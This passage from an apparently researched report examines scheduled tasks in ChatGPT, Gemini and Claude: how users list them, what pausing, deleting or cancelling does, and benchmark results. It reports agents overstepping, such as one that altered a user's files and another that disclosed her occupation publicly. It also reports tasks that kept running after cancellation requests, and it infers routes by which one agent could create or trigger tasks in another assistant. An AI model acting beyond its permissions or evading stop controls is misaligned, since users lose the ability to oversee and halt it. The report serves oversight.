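| To-do list | 62.8% | 17 | 41.7% |
| Optional heartbeat | 65.1% | 22 | 44.4% |
| Heartbeat every 60 minutes | 56.6% | 53 | 44.4% |
| Heartbeat every 30 minutes | 57.8% | 61 | 47.2% |
| Specialists and coordinator | 45.2% | 34 | 20.8% |
| Majority vote | 37.2% | 82 | 38.9% |
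| Unanimous vote | 35.3% | 35 | 23.6% |

The optional heartbeat helped on average, but the imposed ones made results worse overall. Agents nudged every 30 minutes caught more of the jobs that depended on checking the clock or another hidden source, but they still carried out only 15.8% of the jobs whose cue was in a hidden source other than the clock, such as an email. They also took more than twice as many wrong actions as the single agent with no help.

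Scores differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. In Liu and Gabriel's detailed results, the eight models averaged 65.1% with the optional heartbeat, while GPT-5.4 scored 79.1%. Their abstract instead gives 65.1% as the best score of a GPT-5.4 agent. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 78.9% without any help, and the optional heartbeat slightly lowered its score.

Agents in every setup had trouble with changed plans. In one run, the user had moved a job to 11:00, when a routine dose of medicine was also due. The agent, running on Qwen3-32B, checked the clock, took the medicine and missed the other job. At best, agents carried out 47.2% of changed jobs on time. This figure must exclude the two cancellations, since a cancelled job can't be carried out on time. Liu and Gabriel count acting on a cancelled or outdated job as a separate error, but they don't include it in their comparison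 of the setups. The benchmark is therefore stronger evidence that agents mishandle rescheduled jobs than that they ignore cancellations.

*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that keep pending jobs in a separate store. The software removes a one-off job from the store once the agent has acted on it or the user has withdrawn it. In one case, the user planned a call to an insurance desk and then cancelled it. An agent with the new store stayed silent at the appointed time. Two existing memory systems kept the cancelled plan, and an agent using one of them proposed the call again.

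On the same simulated week, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 76% with the new store, up from 52% with no memory system. When Bei and colleagues stopped finished jobs from being removed, false alarms rose. An agent seems to need an explicit way to cross off finished jobs, because it can't do this reliably from a record of past conversations.

These results apply only in part to consumer assistants. When a user deletes a task from ChatGPT's Scheduled page, the software removes the record and no model has to remember anything. A user who asks in conversation to "skip Friday's report this week" relies much more on the model, which must find the right task and change it correctly. Neither study tested requests like this. The results apply better to an agent with a heartbeat and its own list, like OpenClaw, or one that pursues a goal between conversations, like OpenAI's dots. Newer models have surpassed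 the ones in both studies and may do considerably better.

### Replaying a recorded run

*Good to Go* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, May 2026) describes LOOP, an open-source engine that removes the model from most runs of a recurring task. A model carries out the task once while LOOP records every tool the model uses. LOOP then repeats the same steps without a model.

In the paper's example, a task checks the weather in Beijing and adds it to a log. On the first run, the model looks up the time, calls a weather program and writes the result to a file. The engine then checks the recording of that run. It rejects the recording if it contains an error or edits a file by searching for a particular passage, since that passage may be different next time. If the recording passes, the engine replaces the parts that will change, such as the date and the forecast, with placeholders. It starts with the longest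 pieces of text, so it replaces "Beijing, sunny, 25C" before looking for "Beijing" alone. On each later run, it fills the placeholders with new values.

Wang and colleagues replayed one recorded task 100 times, and the engine used the same tools in the same order every time. A replay took 0.90 seconds on average, compared with 7.82 seconds for a run with the model. Replays also save tokens, the units of text by which providers charge for models. Recording uses 1,050 tokens once, and the comparison assumes that every ordinary run uses 500. By that calculation, replays save 93% of the tokens over a month for a daily task and 99.98% for one that runs every five minutes.

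The title also includes a 99% success rate, for which there is much less evidence. Wang and colleagues don't report how many tasks succeeded or failed. Instead, they calculate that if a model gets a task right 99% of the time, the chance that thirty daily runs all go well is 0.99 to the power of 30, or about 74%. With a recording, only the first run can go wrong, so the chance stays at 99%, provided that replays never fail. By the same reasoning, in the remaining 1% of cases the engine repeats the mistake every day.

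The engine can't choose between steps based on what it finds, and it doesn't check whether a result makes sense. If the weather service changed its format, the engine could keep filing meaningless results. When a recording fails the initial checks, the task goes back to using the model for every run.

This method would suit some consumer tasks. Checking a stock price at four o'clock takes the same steps every day, but the 7 a.m. summary of calendar and email requires a judgment about which messages matter. Claude starts a full session with a model for each scheduled run, and OpenAI's and Google's help pages on scheduling don't describe replaying recorded steps. Recording would give users a fixed list of steps to read before the next run, which they now lack.

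## Who can see which tasks exist

Users have to find a task before they can read its instructions or stop it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each give the account holder a page that lists scheduled tasks. An employer, a relative or another company's assistant sees less, if anything. Even the account holder may have to open several pages to find every task, because all three companies keep more than one list.

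### The account holder's lists

ChatGPT's Scheduled page shows users their current tasks, with schedules and results, and lets them resume paused tasks. When the page appeared in June 2026, CMOtech noted that users had previously managed tasks through their notification settings and the menus of individual tasks. Both routes now lead to the Scheduled page. OpenAI does not say how long a finished task stays there.

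The web version of ChatGPT is the most reliable place to see scheduled tasks. Some versions of the desktop app have no Scheduled page, and OpenAI directs their users to the web. The desktop app can display an existing event-triggered task, but users can change its trigger only on the web or in a supported mobile app.

Google keeps the list of scheduled actions in Gemini's settings. On the web, the list is under "Settings & help", according to *Schedule actions in Gemini Apps*. In 2025, 9to5Google found it in the profile menu on Android, where users could see when each action was scheduled and pause or delete it. The web version also let users rename an action and rewrite its prompt. Each action's results appear in its own chat.

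Google's newer agent, Tasks (formerly Spark), has a separate Schedules page. As Google's *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark* described it in July 2026, the page sorts schedules into Ongoing, Paused and Completed. "Ongoing" includes schedules waiting for their next run. The panel beside a task's thread shows only that task's schedules.

The route to this page has since changed. Google brought schedules to the Gemini app for Mac on 30 June, according to its *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026). Since the October redesign of the mobile app, the "Scheduled" menu item has shown current, past and ongoing tasks. Kerns also described a new "All" item that combines chats and tasks in one filterable history, but had not yet seen the redesign on the web. By November, Google's *Meet Tasks in Gemini* told users to flip a switch in the main chat from "Chat" to "Tasks". The July instructions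 start with a "Switch to Spark" button that may no longer exist, so anyone following them might have to search for the list.

Claude's left sidebar has a "Scheduled" link on the web, desktop and mobile. It opens a page that lists all the Cowork tasks the user has created, with upcoming and past runs.

Claude Code's desktop page gives the most detailed history. Anthropic says it records every past run of a local task, including those that Claude skipped. Hovering over a skipped run shows the reason: the computer was asleep, the previous run was still in progress, or other tasks were already running. This helps when a task reports only changes, because the user can tell whether it found nothing or never ran.

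The table compares what the companies say each list shows. A dash means that the help pages don't say.

| List | Timing | Past runs | Paused tasks | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: Scheduled | Schedule | Results | Yes | — |
| Gemini: scheduled actions | Schedule | In the action's chat | Yes | — |
| Gemini Tasks: Schedules | Schedule | — | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Cowork: Scheduled | Upcoming runs | Yes | Yes | — |
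| Claude Code desktop: Scheduled | Schedule | Yes, with skipped runs | Yes | — |

### Several lists at one provider

Someone who uses ChatGPT for reminders and Codex for programming has two lists to check, because Codex keeps its own automations.

Google's lists are easier to mix up. Before Spark, Google had an experimental feature called Gemini Agent, which also handled multi-step jobs. As of March 2026, according to Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps*, recurring tasks made with it went into the user's scheduled actions. A subscriber who asked Gemini Agent for a morning briefing in March would have to look for it in Gemini's settings, while a briefing requested from Spark in June would be on the Schedules page.

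Anthropic has two pages called "Scheduled", one for Cowork and one in the Code tab of the desktop app. The Code page lists both Claude Code's cloud tasks and its local ones, which run only on the user's machine. Anthropic does not say that Cowork tasks appear there, so it seems safest to check both pages.

Claude Code can also repeat a prompt during an open session with the /loop command. Anthropic presents this as a third way to schedule work, but its description of the Code page mentions only local and cloud tasks. A repeating job in an open session may therefore be missing from the page.

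The Code tab's sidebar can also show tasks in a group called "Scheduled". In the current layout, the user has to turn the group on, and the option appears only if at least one task is active. Someone whose tasks are all paused has to open the full page to see them.

### Asking the assistant

It would be easier to ask the assistant what it has scheduled. In its guide to local tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic says a user can type "show me my scheduled tasks" in any desktop session. Anthropic doesn't say whether the answer also covers cloud tasks.

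Google's instructions are narrower. Users can ask Gemini to change a scheduled action in that action's chat, or a schedule in its task's thread, but they have to find the right conversation first. OpenAI explains how to create a task by chatting but sends users to the Scheduled page to review all their tasks.

ChatGPT and Gemini may be able to list scheduled tasks on request. But a language model that can't look up the list might answer confidently from the current conversation or its memory of earlier ones. A reply that no tasks are scheduled is therefore weaker evidence than an empty scheduled-tasks page.

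Since November, some users in the United States have also been able to manage Google's Tasks by text message. Releasebot's *Gemini Spark Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which copies Google's announcements, mentions scheduled check-ins that arrive in a private text thread. A user may therefore see a scheduled task's output every day without opening the app that lists the task.

### Workplace administrators

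Which scheduled tasks an employer can see depends on the product and the plan. OpenAI offers large customers a Compliance API, which lets their software retrieve records from their ChatGPT workspace. OpenAI says these records include scheduled tasks. Legal teams use such tools to collect evidence, and security teams use them to look for leaks.

Access is limited even within a company. According to OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation*, a workspace owner or administrator has to create a special key, and only an owner can grant broad access to compliance data. A team manager can't use the API to read an employee's tasks without being given access.

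The platform provides a log of events, which OpenAI keeps for 30 days, and a way for the company's software to query what exists at that moment. The help pages don't specify which of these covers scheduled tasks, and this could determine whether a company can see older ones. Suppose an employee created a daily task in September and the company first connected its software in December. A query would find the task, but a log that recorded only its creation would no longer contain it unless the company had been saving the logs since September. OpenAI advises customers who need longer records to download the logs continuously.

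The platform is available only to Enterprise and Edu workspaces, not to ChatGPT Business customers. OpenAI's help page on tasks describes no other way for an administrator to list them, so a small firm may have to ask its employees what they have scheduled.

Even on Enterprise, OpenAI leaves shared task links and the snapshots they contain out of the records. If an employee shares a task and later removes a confidential project's name from it, the name can remain in the snapshot, where the company's compliance software would not find it. Since outsiders can't open a workspace link, this is more likely to cause trouble in an internal investigation than to leak the name.

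Employees also can't hide a task behind a PIN. ChatGPT lets users lock individual chats, but it doesn't support scheduled tasks in locked chats, and OpenAI tells users to delete a chat's tasks before locking it. In Enterprise and Edu workspaces, messages from locked chats remain available through the Compliance Platform.

Google's *Export Gemini data* describes a tool that lets administrators export users' prompts and Gemini's draft responses, including drafts the user never saw. It does not mention scheduled actions. If an employee asked for one in a chat, the export would presumably include the request, but the administrator could not tell from the request whether the action is still active.

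Some organizations also use Vault, Google's archive for workplace data. If they allow employees to delete Gemini chats, Google hides a deleted chat from the employee but keeps it for as long as the organization's rules require, according to Google's *Control temporary chats and chat deletion in the Gemini App*. So even after an employee deletes the chat in which they requested a task, the employer could still have that chat.

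As of July, Google's Spark agent did not work with company or school accounts, so employers had no Spark schedules to oversee. Anthropic lets administrators on Team and Enterprise plans turn Cowork on or off for their organization. This setting controls who can create tasks, but Anthropic's scheduling page describes a task list only for the person who created the tasks.

### The provider

A company that stores and runs tasks on its servers is technically able to find every one. OpenAI's software already checks for inactive tasks to pause them, and Anthropic moved many users' local Cowork tasks to the cloud. Neither requires an employee to read the tasks' contents.

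Google says in its privacy notice of 10 August 2026 that human reviewers, including some at outside companies, see some of the data it collects from Gemini users, and it asks users not to enter confidential information. It is unclear whether the reviewers see stored schedules as well as chats. The results of a scheduled action arrive in a chat, so reviewers could see a private detail there even if they never see the schedule.

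A provider may also keep a record after the customer has lost access to it. OpenAI can retain data internally for up to 30 days after a company deletes it through OpenAI's Compliance API. The API also can't delete what OpenAI has logged for its own audits and security.

### Relatives and executors

OpenAI leaves scheduled tasks, shared task links and their snapshots out of data exports from personal ChatGPT accounts, so an export is not a complete record. The export does include some information about shared conversations. Someone sorting out another person's accounts, for example, could find the shared conversation links and wrongly conclude that the export covered tasks as well.

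Users can download their Gemini data through Takeout, Google's export service. Google's *Download your Gemini Apps data* has users tick a separate box for Gems, customized versions of Gemini. It is unclear whether the download includes scheduled tasks, so an export without any is poor evidence that the account has none.

A relative who doesn't have the login sees mostly indirect signs of scheduled tasks. Gemini's notifications can appear on a locked phone, depending on its settings, and ChatGPT can send task updates by email. Someone with access to the phone or the mailbox might notice that a report arrives every Monday, but a monitoring task that finds nothing sends no notification or email. A card statement might show a subscription, but free accounts can have scheduled tasks too.

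A shared link from a personal ChatGPT account is an exception, because people can read it without the owner's login. OpenAI tells users to delete these links before they delete their account, which suggests that closing the account may not remove them. An executor with legitimate access should probably check the Scheduled page before closing the account.

The companies' help pages on scheduling give no procedure for relatives or executors to request access. Such requests presumably fall under each company's general account rules, and an executor would do better to ask the provider than to guess a password.

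### Another company's assistant

An assistant can sometimes see a competitor's tasks through the same pages the user sees. Google built Gemini Agent to work in a web browser, including on sites where the user signs in. Such an agent could in principle open ChatGPT's Scheduled page and read the list. It would need the user's signed-in session, and the site might block it or ask for another login.

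Programs can also find some tasks through files on the user's computer. Claude Code saves the prompt of each local task in a file called SKILL.md, inside a folder named after the task. Any program that can read the user's files, including another company's agent, could learn what the task is supposed to do. But the file doesn't contain the schedule or show whether the task is active. Deleting a task in the app also leaves its folder on disk until the user removes it separately. An agent that searched only these folders could therefore report a deleted task, and it would miss every task in the cloud.

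Since June 2026, users have also been able to connect their own apps to Google's agent through the MCP standard. An agent connected this way can see only what the other service makes available. Permission to read someone's Slack messages, for example, doesn't let the agent see which ChatGPT tasks read them.

### An inventory at three providers

Suppose Lena has one personal account each with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. She also writes code with Codex and Claude Code on her laptop. To list everything she has scheduled, she has to open six pages:

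1. ChatGPT's Scheduled page, on the web
2. the automations in Codex
3. the scheduled actions in Gemini's settings
4. the schedules for Google's Tasks
5. Claude's Scheduled page for Cowork
6. the Scheduled page in the Code tab of Claude's desktop app

If she didn't program, four checks would be enough. If she also has local Claude Code tasks on an older laptop, she should check that laptop too, because the task files are on its disk. That brings the total to seven. A second ChatGPT account at work, with Codex, would bring it to nine.

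She should write down the paused tasks as well as the active ones, since someone could resume a paused task later. She also has to read each entry closely, because there is no documented field showing who created it. A task with an unfamiliar title could be one she requested months ago, or one that the provider or another program added.

Lena could still miss several things. The six pages won't show her other people's copies of tasks from her shared ChatGPT links. They may not show a /loop command in an open Claude Code session, or the work of one of OpenAI's dots, which may have no schedule to list. If she once installed OpenClaw on a rented server, its heartbeat and cron jobs are on that server. She may also have forgotten an entire account. Searching her email for old task notifications could help her find it, but not if its tasks only sent notifications to her phone.

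## What stops a task and what does not

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all let users pause or delete a scheduled task on the page that lists it. Users may also try to stop a task by deleting a chat, disconnecting an app or ending a subscription, but the effect depends on the product.

Stopping can also mean several things. Suppose a task archives newsletters every morning at eight, and at 8:02 its owner notices that it is archiving invoices too. She might want any of four outcomes:

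- interrupt the current run, so that no more invoices disappear
- pause future runs, so that nothing happens tomorrow but she can bring the task back
- delete the task, so that she would have to create it again
- undo past effects, which here means moving the invoices back to the inbox

### What each action does

The table matches common actions to these four outcomes. "All" means ChatGPT, Gemini's scheduled actions, the Gemini agent and Claude Cowork. "Unknown" means the company's help pages on scheduling don't include this information.

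| User action | Product | Current run interrupted | Future runs paused | Task deleted | Past effects undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the task | All | Unknown | Yes | No | Unknown |
| Delete the task | All | Unknown | Yes, permanently | Yes | Unknown |
| Delete or archive the chat | ChatGPT | Unknown | Yes | No | Unknown |
| Delete the task's thread | Gemini agent | Unknown | Yes, permanently | Yes | Unknown |
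| Delete or archive the chat | Gemini scheduled actions, Claude | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Disconnect an app | ChatGPT | Unknown | Perhaps, if event-triggered | Unknown | Unknown |
| Disconnect an app | Gemini, Claude | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Cancel the subscription | Gemini agent | No | Yes | No | Unknown |
| Cancel the subscription | ChatGPT, Claude | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
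| Switch off the agent feature | Gemini agent | Yes, paused | Yes | No | No |
| Switch off the agent feature | ChatGPT, Claude | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Sign out | All | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Delete the account | All | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

"Unknown" in the last column almost certainly means no, since changing a schedule can't recall an email that a run has already sent. None of the companies says whether pausing or deleting a task interrupts a run already under way, and this matters more. The owner of the newsletter task could delete it at 8:03 and still lose invoices until the run finished. She would do better to stop the run first, if the product lets her, and then pause or delete the task.

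After pausing a task, a ChatGPT user can check the Scheduled page to confirm that the pause worked. The page shows which tasks are active, which are paused and when each will run next, according to OpenAI's user guide, *scheduled tasks*.

Disconnecting an app affects only the tasks that use it. If a ChatGPT user disconnects Gmail, a daily stock-price check should keep running. A task that responds to new emails probably won't, because OpenAI tells users whose event-triggered task hasn't run to check that the app is still connected. OpenAI doesn't say whether such a task pauses or waits for the app to be reconnected. If it waits, it might start working again when the user reconnects Gmail for another purpose.

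Signing out probably doesn't stop a task that runs in the cloud, because the task doesn't need the user's phone or laptop. Deleting the account presumably ends its tasks, since they would have no account to run in, but deleting the tasks first is safer. Neither signing out nor deleting the account would stop copies that other people have made from a shared link.

Turning off notifications only hides a task, because the runs can continue.

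### Deleting the conversation

When a user deletes a task's chat in ChatGPT, the task stays on the Scheduled page but is paused. In the Gemini agent, deleting a task's thread deletes every schedule in that thread.

Deleting a chat pauses its scheduled task because the task is tied to the conversation where its results appear, according to a reply in *Scheduled tasks continue in the same chat*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum. The reply is signed Mark G., who appears to work for OpenAI, and answers Paul_Lee1's question about why every result arrives in the original conversation and not in a new one. OpenAI doesn't say where the results would go if the user resumed the task after deleting the chat.

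A ChatGPT user who clears out old chats may therefore leave behind paused tasks, any of which could start again with one click. A Gemini user who does the same could lose schedules without meaning to. For example, if a thread about a business trip contains a daily news update on the destination and an alert for flight delays, deleting the thread would remove both.

Deleting a ChatGPT task is less risky than deleting its chat. The chat stays in place, so the user can still read the old results and the original request.

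### Cancelling the subscription

When a user cancels a Google AI subscription, or moves to one that doesn't include the agent, Google pauses the user's schedules but doesn't delete them. Tasks already in progress will finish. If a user cancelled at 8:02 to stop the newsletter task, today's run would still finish, but tomorrow's wouldn't start.

Google gives no time limit, so it isn't clear how long "finish" could take. Google defines a task as a high-level goal, and its example is planning and managing a trip to London, which could go on for weeks. Presumably the agent finishes only the work it is doing at that moment.

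These rules also date from before Google made the agent free in several countries. A user in the United States who cancels now may keep access to the agent, and perhaps the schedules will keep running too. Where cancelling pauses the schedules, Google says users can subscribe again to resume these features, but it doesn't say whether the schedules restart automatically.

A ChatGPT Plus subscriber can have more active tasks than a free user and can run them more often. If that subscriber stops paying, something has to change, but OpenAI's help page on tasks doesn't say which tasks would continue or how often they would run. Claude's scheduled tasks require a paid plan, so they presumably stop when the plan ends. Anthropic doesn't say whether it would pause or delete them.

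### Switching the agent off and on again

Google gives users a single switch that turns off the whole agent, which pauses all tasks and schedules. This is the broadest stop that any of the three companies describes on its scheduling pages, and it is useful when a user can't tell which schedule is causing trouble.

Google says Gemini "will automatically resume paused tasks & schedules" when the user turns the agent back on. Suppose a user pauses one of her six schedules because it keeps misfiling her receipts, then turns the agent off for a holiday. When she turns it back on, the other five schedules resume, and the faulty one might too, because Google doesn't distinguish between schedules she paused and those paused when she turned the agent off.

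She may also find it hard to fix the faulty schedule before turning the agent back on. In Google's instructions, the same button leads to the Schedules page and to turning the agent on, so she might not be able to reach the list while the agent is off. Deleting the schedule before turning the agent off would be safer. A completed schedule doesn't pose this problem, since Google lets users delete it but not edit or resume it.

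The switch also deletes the agent's remote browser data, including saved sign-ins, and its files on the remote computer. A schedule that resumes in January might therefore start on time but stop at a sign-in page. Google does not delete the browsing data in the user's own copy of Chrome, the task threads, or any files that the agent created or changed.

Users can also turn off only the agent's ability to browse with Chrome on a particular device. Google doesn't say that this affects the remote browser, so it is probably a poor way to stop a schedule.

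Workplace administrators can also restrict tasks in ChatGPT and Claude. On ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, members can create event-triggered tasks only if an administrator has allowed them. On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, an administrator can turn Cowork off. Neither company's scheduling page explains what happens to existing tasks when an administrator withdraws access, or whether they resume when the administrator restores it.

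### Tasks that pause by themselves

A task may also stop because nobody seems to be using it. OpenAI says that inactive tasks may pause automatically but doesn't define "inactive". The forum post *Scheduled task paused automaticaly* suggests that leaving results unread may count. It describes a daily check of a website that ChatGPT kept pausing with the message "Too many unread executions".

The writer had opened the notification every day and read the result in the chat. The post suggests that ChatGPT may have counted only results opened in the task panel. The problem recurred over several weeks. A second user complained that a scheduler shouldn't decide for itself when to stop. The post is undated, so OpenAI may have changed the rule since.

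If ChatGPT still works this way, automatic pausing offers modest protection against forgotten tasks. It would pause a daily report that nobody reads. A monitoring task may keep running for longer, because it leaves no unread results to count when it finds nothing. OpenAI doesn't say how it treats that case.

Google may also turn off a scheduled action in Gemini chats because of inactivity. According to *Schedule actions in Gemini Apps*, the user can turn it on again "by viewing the chat". This could mean that the chat contains a button for resuming the action, or that opening the chat is enough. If so, a user looking through old conversations could restart a task by accident.

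Neither Google's pages on the newer agent nor Anthropic's page on Cowork mentions pausing tasks for inactivity. But in Google Cloud's Gemini Enterprise, the credentials a schedule uses expire unless the user refreshes them every 14 days.

An automatic pause can also do harm. The person who relied on the website check would have gone several mornings without a report before finding out why, and might have taken the missing reports as good news.

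### Stopping a run that has already started

The Stop button in Chrome's side panel ends only the Gemini agent's web browsing. The agent may then abandon the task, but it may also continue the task another way unless the user presses Stop in the agent's text box.

This design can be useful when a user wants the agent to stop clicking around in Chrome but still finish a report from the information it has. But a user who presses Stop because the agent is about to order the wrong thing wants it to stop altogether, and could close the side panel believing that the task was over.

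Disconnecting an app may fail for a similar reason. In March 2026, Google warned users of Gemini Agent, Spark's predecessor, that if they asked it to use Gmail in the web browser, it might do so even with Gmail disconnected from Gemini, because the signed-in browser gave it another route to the mailbox. Google doesn't repeat the warning on its October page about Spark, but Spark can also use websites where the user has signed in, so it may be able to do the same.

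All of these buttons require the user to be present, so they do not help with the unintended offline actions that Google warns about. Google gave almost the same warning about Gemini Agent in March, so the problem has persisted through at least one redesign.

If a scheduled task goes wrong while a user is on a plane without internet access, she can't press Stop until she lands. The agent should wait for her approval before it sends a message or buys something, which limits the damage. But Google says that Gemini can make bulk changes to private items in Google Tasks, Google's to-do list, and delete them, without asking. A task meant to clear finished errands could therefore delete unfinished ones too.

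Stopping a task does not reverse the changes it has already made. The panel beside the task's thread shows the steps Gemini has completed and the files it has read or updated. To reverse a change in Calendar, Docs or another Workspace service, the user follows the link in the agent's confirmation and corrects it by hand. This is easy enough for one meeting moved to the wrong day, but it would be tedious after a run that affected forty emails.

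### Stops that depend on the model

When a user pauses a task on its page, the scheduler stops running it without involving the model. If the user instead types "stop sending me this" into a chat, the scheduler stops running the task only after the model changes the task's stored record. If the model replies without changing the record, the task will run again at its next scheduled time.

A stop condition in the stored prompt, such as "stop once the package arrives", also depends on the model. Something has to determine on each run whether the package has arrived. OpenAI doesn't say how ChatGPT checks the end condition of a monitoring task, but the model presumably has to judge whether a condition has been met if recognizing it takes some reading.

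The companies don't publish enough of their code for outsiders to see which limits the software enforces, but open-source projects do. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) examines the code and prompts of twelve such projects, chosen from 93 eligible ones. It focuses on AI companions, which people treat as friends or partners, but includes assistants that also have timers, memory and unprompted messages. For each project, it records whether code enforces a limit or the prompt only contains an instruction to respect it.

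GAIA, one of the assistants, uses both code and prompts to stop tasks. Its scheduler checks a task's status in code before starting it. If a background run starts by mistake anyway, GAIA relies on a prompt to make the model stop without notifying the user, and Feng and colleagues found no code to enforce this. GAIA also relies on a prompt to keep the model from repeating an offer that the user has declined.

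OpenClaw also uses both code and a prompt. In the recurring job that Feng and colleagues examined, code skips the run if the checklist is empty. If the checklist has items but there is nothing useful to do, the model's prompt includes an instruction to answer with a code word meaning "no reply". An owner who wants the job to stop acting would therefore be better off emptying the checklist than adding a line that says "do nothing for now".

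A task can also act by default. A companion add-on called dylan-heartbeat runs the model after the user has been silent for a while, and normally sends the model's text to the user's phone unless the model produces the exact marker NO_ACTION. If the model wrote "I'll leave her in peace today" without the marker, that sentence would presumably arrive as a notification. In contrast, the assistant Sentient has code that holds back notifications during quiet hours, regardless of the model's output.

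Some limits depend on both the model and the code. In Leon, another assistant, a model judges whether the user's reply to a suggestion was a refusal. If the model classifies it as one, the program suggests similar things less often and waits longer between suggestions. Even if the code applies that rule perfectly, the model could misjudge a reply such as "maybe later" and trigger the rule by mistake or fail to trigger it.

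Feng and colleagues didn't run any of the twelve programs, so they show where a limit depends on the model following instructions but not how often a model fails to follow them. A good current model might follow GAIA's instruction nearly every time. They also left out commercial products without public code, so their study doesn't show which limits ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude enforces. They do make a strong case that users can't tell from conversation alone whether an assistant stays silent because code prevents a message or because the model followed its prompt.

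They also interviewed ten women who had built or modified their own companions. One woman's agent changed files on her computer and broke its own messaging connection. She then restricted it to read-only access. Another woman's agent revealed her occupation in a forum post. She had it delete and revise the post, and afterwards it generally consulted her first. Read-only access, if the software enforces it, prevents further changes to the files even when the model makes a bad decision, whereas the second woman's arrangement works only as long as the agent keeps consulting her. These are the women's own accounts, which the researchers didn't check against the software.

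### Reports of tasks that kept running

User reports suggest that asking ChatGPT in chat to cancel a task can fail. In the forum thread *Can't stop task on ChatGPT 4o with scheduled Tasks*, a user describes a daily update on Apple's share price that continued for weeks despite repeated requests to cancel it. Another user wanted to be able to say "stop all tasks". A reply pointed to the page for managing tasks, which might have solved the first user's problem.

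Another user in the same thread had created a task soon after the feature launched, and it kept sending notifications although it didn't appear on the tasks page with the others. The user called it a "zombie task" and eventually turned off all of ChatGPT's notifications. If the account is accurate, the tasks page didn't list every task, so checking it more carefully wouldn't have helped.

Codex users have had trouble stopping runs in progress. In *Unable to cancel Codex task*, the stop button produced the message "Failed to cancel task" and the job stayed as it was. *Codex tasks are running and will not stop* (mutabletao, 2025) describes jobs that had failed but still appeared to be running, and that blocked any further work. These were ordinary coding jobs, not scheduled ones, but they show that a stop button can fail even when the user is present. In mutabletao's case, though, the display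 may have been wrong and the work already over.

These posts are weak evidence. They are unverified, and the ones about scheduled tasks are undated, although the zombie task seems to date from early 2025. OpenAI has rebuilt the task list since then. No poster describes deleting a task from the list and then seeing it run again, which would be a more serious fault than a model ignoring a request in chat. The posts also don't show how common these problems were, since people whose tasks stop normally have little reason to post.

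## When one agent sets up tasks in another assistant

An agent that can use a web browser, call an online service or send email can also set up tasks in another company's assistant. The stop buttons from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic work only on each company's own products, so stopping the agent may leave those tasks running in the other assistant. The user may never have seen the page that lists them.

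### Routes from one assistant to another

The most general way for an agent to reach another assistant is through the browser. When Google's agent works in the user's own copy of Chrome, it has access to every site where the user is signed in. With permission, it can also use logins saved in Chrome's password manager. ChatGPT and Claude both have web pages with a button for creating a scheduled task, so an agent that can fill in forms could create, pause or delete one there. It might even click the "Schedule" button that Claude shows to get the user's approval, because the click would come from the user's signed-in account.

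None of the three companies documents an agent doing this in a competitor's product, so this route is an inference from what the products can do. Several safeguards could prevent it. Google's agent asks for confirmation before it browses or submits a form, though a user who has just told it to set up a price alert in ChatGPT would presumably confirm. It is also meant to visit only sites relevant to the task. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes a blocklist of sites that the company's earlier browsing agent couldn't visit. OpenAI has replaced that agent with ChatGPT Work and a cloud browser, but a company could use a similar blocklist to keep its agent out of a rival's assistant.

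Anthropic documents a more direct way to start Claude Code's cloud tasks. The user opens a task on the web, adds an API trigger and generates a token, a secret string that works like a password for that one task. Any program that sends the token to the task's web address starts a run and receives a link to it. Anthropic's examples are a monitoring tool that reports an error and a script that requests a check after new software goes live, but an agent could send the same request. The token can only start runs, so an agent with no other access can't cancel the runs it starts.

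Claude Code's `/schedule` command creates cloud tasks from a conversation. An agent that can type commands on a computer where the user is logged in to Claude Code could presumably use it. Anthropic disables the command inside cloud sessions, so one cloud task can't use it to create another. Users also have to generate API tokens on the web rather than from the command line.

An agent with access to the user's files could change an existing task. According to Anthropic, edits to a local Claude Code task's prompt file take effect on the next run. An agent could therefore turn a weekly check for software updates into a different weekly job, but it couldn't make the job daily, because the file doesn't contain the schedule.

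An agent can start a task in another assistant without having access to that assistant, by sending a message that the task responds to. If a ChatGPT task responds to emails from a certain address, an agent that sends email from that address starts a run. An agent can similarly trigger a Gemini schedule that monitors a Gmail filter, a ChatGPT task that monitors a Slack channel, or a Claude Code task that responds to activity on GitHub. The companies document that their agents can send messages and that messages can start tasks, but they don't mention any setting that would make a task ignore messages written by another AI system.

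| Route | What an agent could do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Signed-in browser | Create, edit, pause or delete tasks | Inferred from product pages |
| API trigger in Claude Code | Start a run of an existing cloud task | Anthropic documents it for any program with the token |
| `/schedule` in Claude Code | Create, change or start cloud tasks | Documented for users, inferred for other agents |
| Task file on the computer | Change the prompt of a local Claude Code task | Documented for users, inferred for other agents |
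| Email, Slack or GitHub | Start a run of an event-triggered task | Both halves documented, the combination inferred |
| Chat between OpenClaw agents | Start exchanges and standing jobs | Observed by Shapira and colleagues |

An agent can often start work more easily than it can end it. A user, or an agent typing on the user's behalf, can ask Claude in a desktop session to create or pause a local task, but deleting the task requires the Delete button on its page. Anthropic's form rejects intervals shorter than an hour, but Claude can schedule a local task every 30 minutes if asked.

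### A house move with two leftover tasks

In this hypothetical example, Nadia lives in the United States and is moving house on Saturday 28 November 2026. She asks an agent on her laptop to arrange the move. She has a ChatGPT Plus account, also uses Gemini's agent, and is signed in to both in the browser that the laptop agent controls.

On Monday 2 November, the agent opens ChatGPT and asks it to check van-hire prices every hour and send a notification if one falls below $90. It then asks Gemini to watch for emails from the removal firm and draft a reply to each. At 6 p.m. on Thursday, Nadia decides to handle the move herself and stops the agent.

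The van price check runs again within an hour of her stopping the agent, and every hour after that. By 6 p.m. on moving day, 23 days later, it has run 552 times, unless OpenAI has paused it for inactivity. Each run may have used some of her plan's allowance, and the check counts toward her limit of five active tasks. If the agent didn't set an end date or a stopping condition, the check will continue after she has moved.

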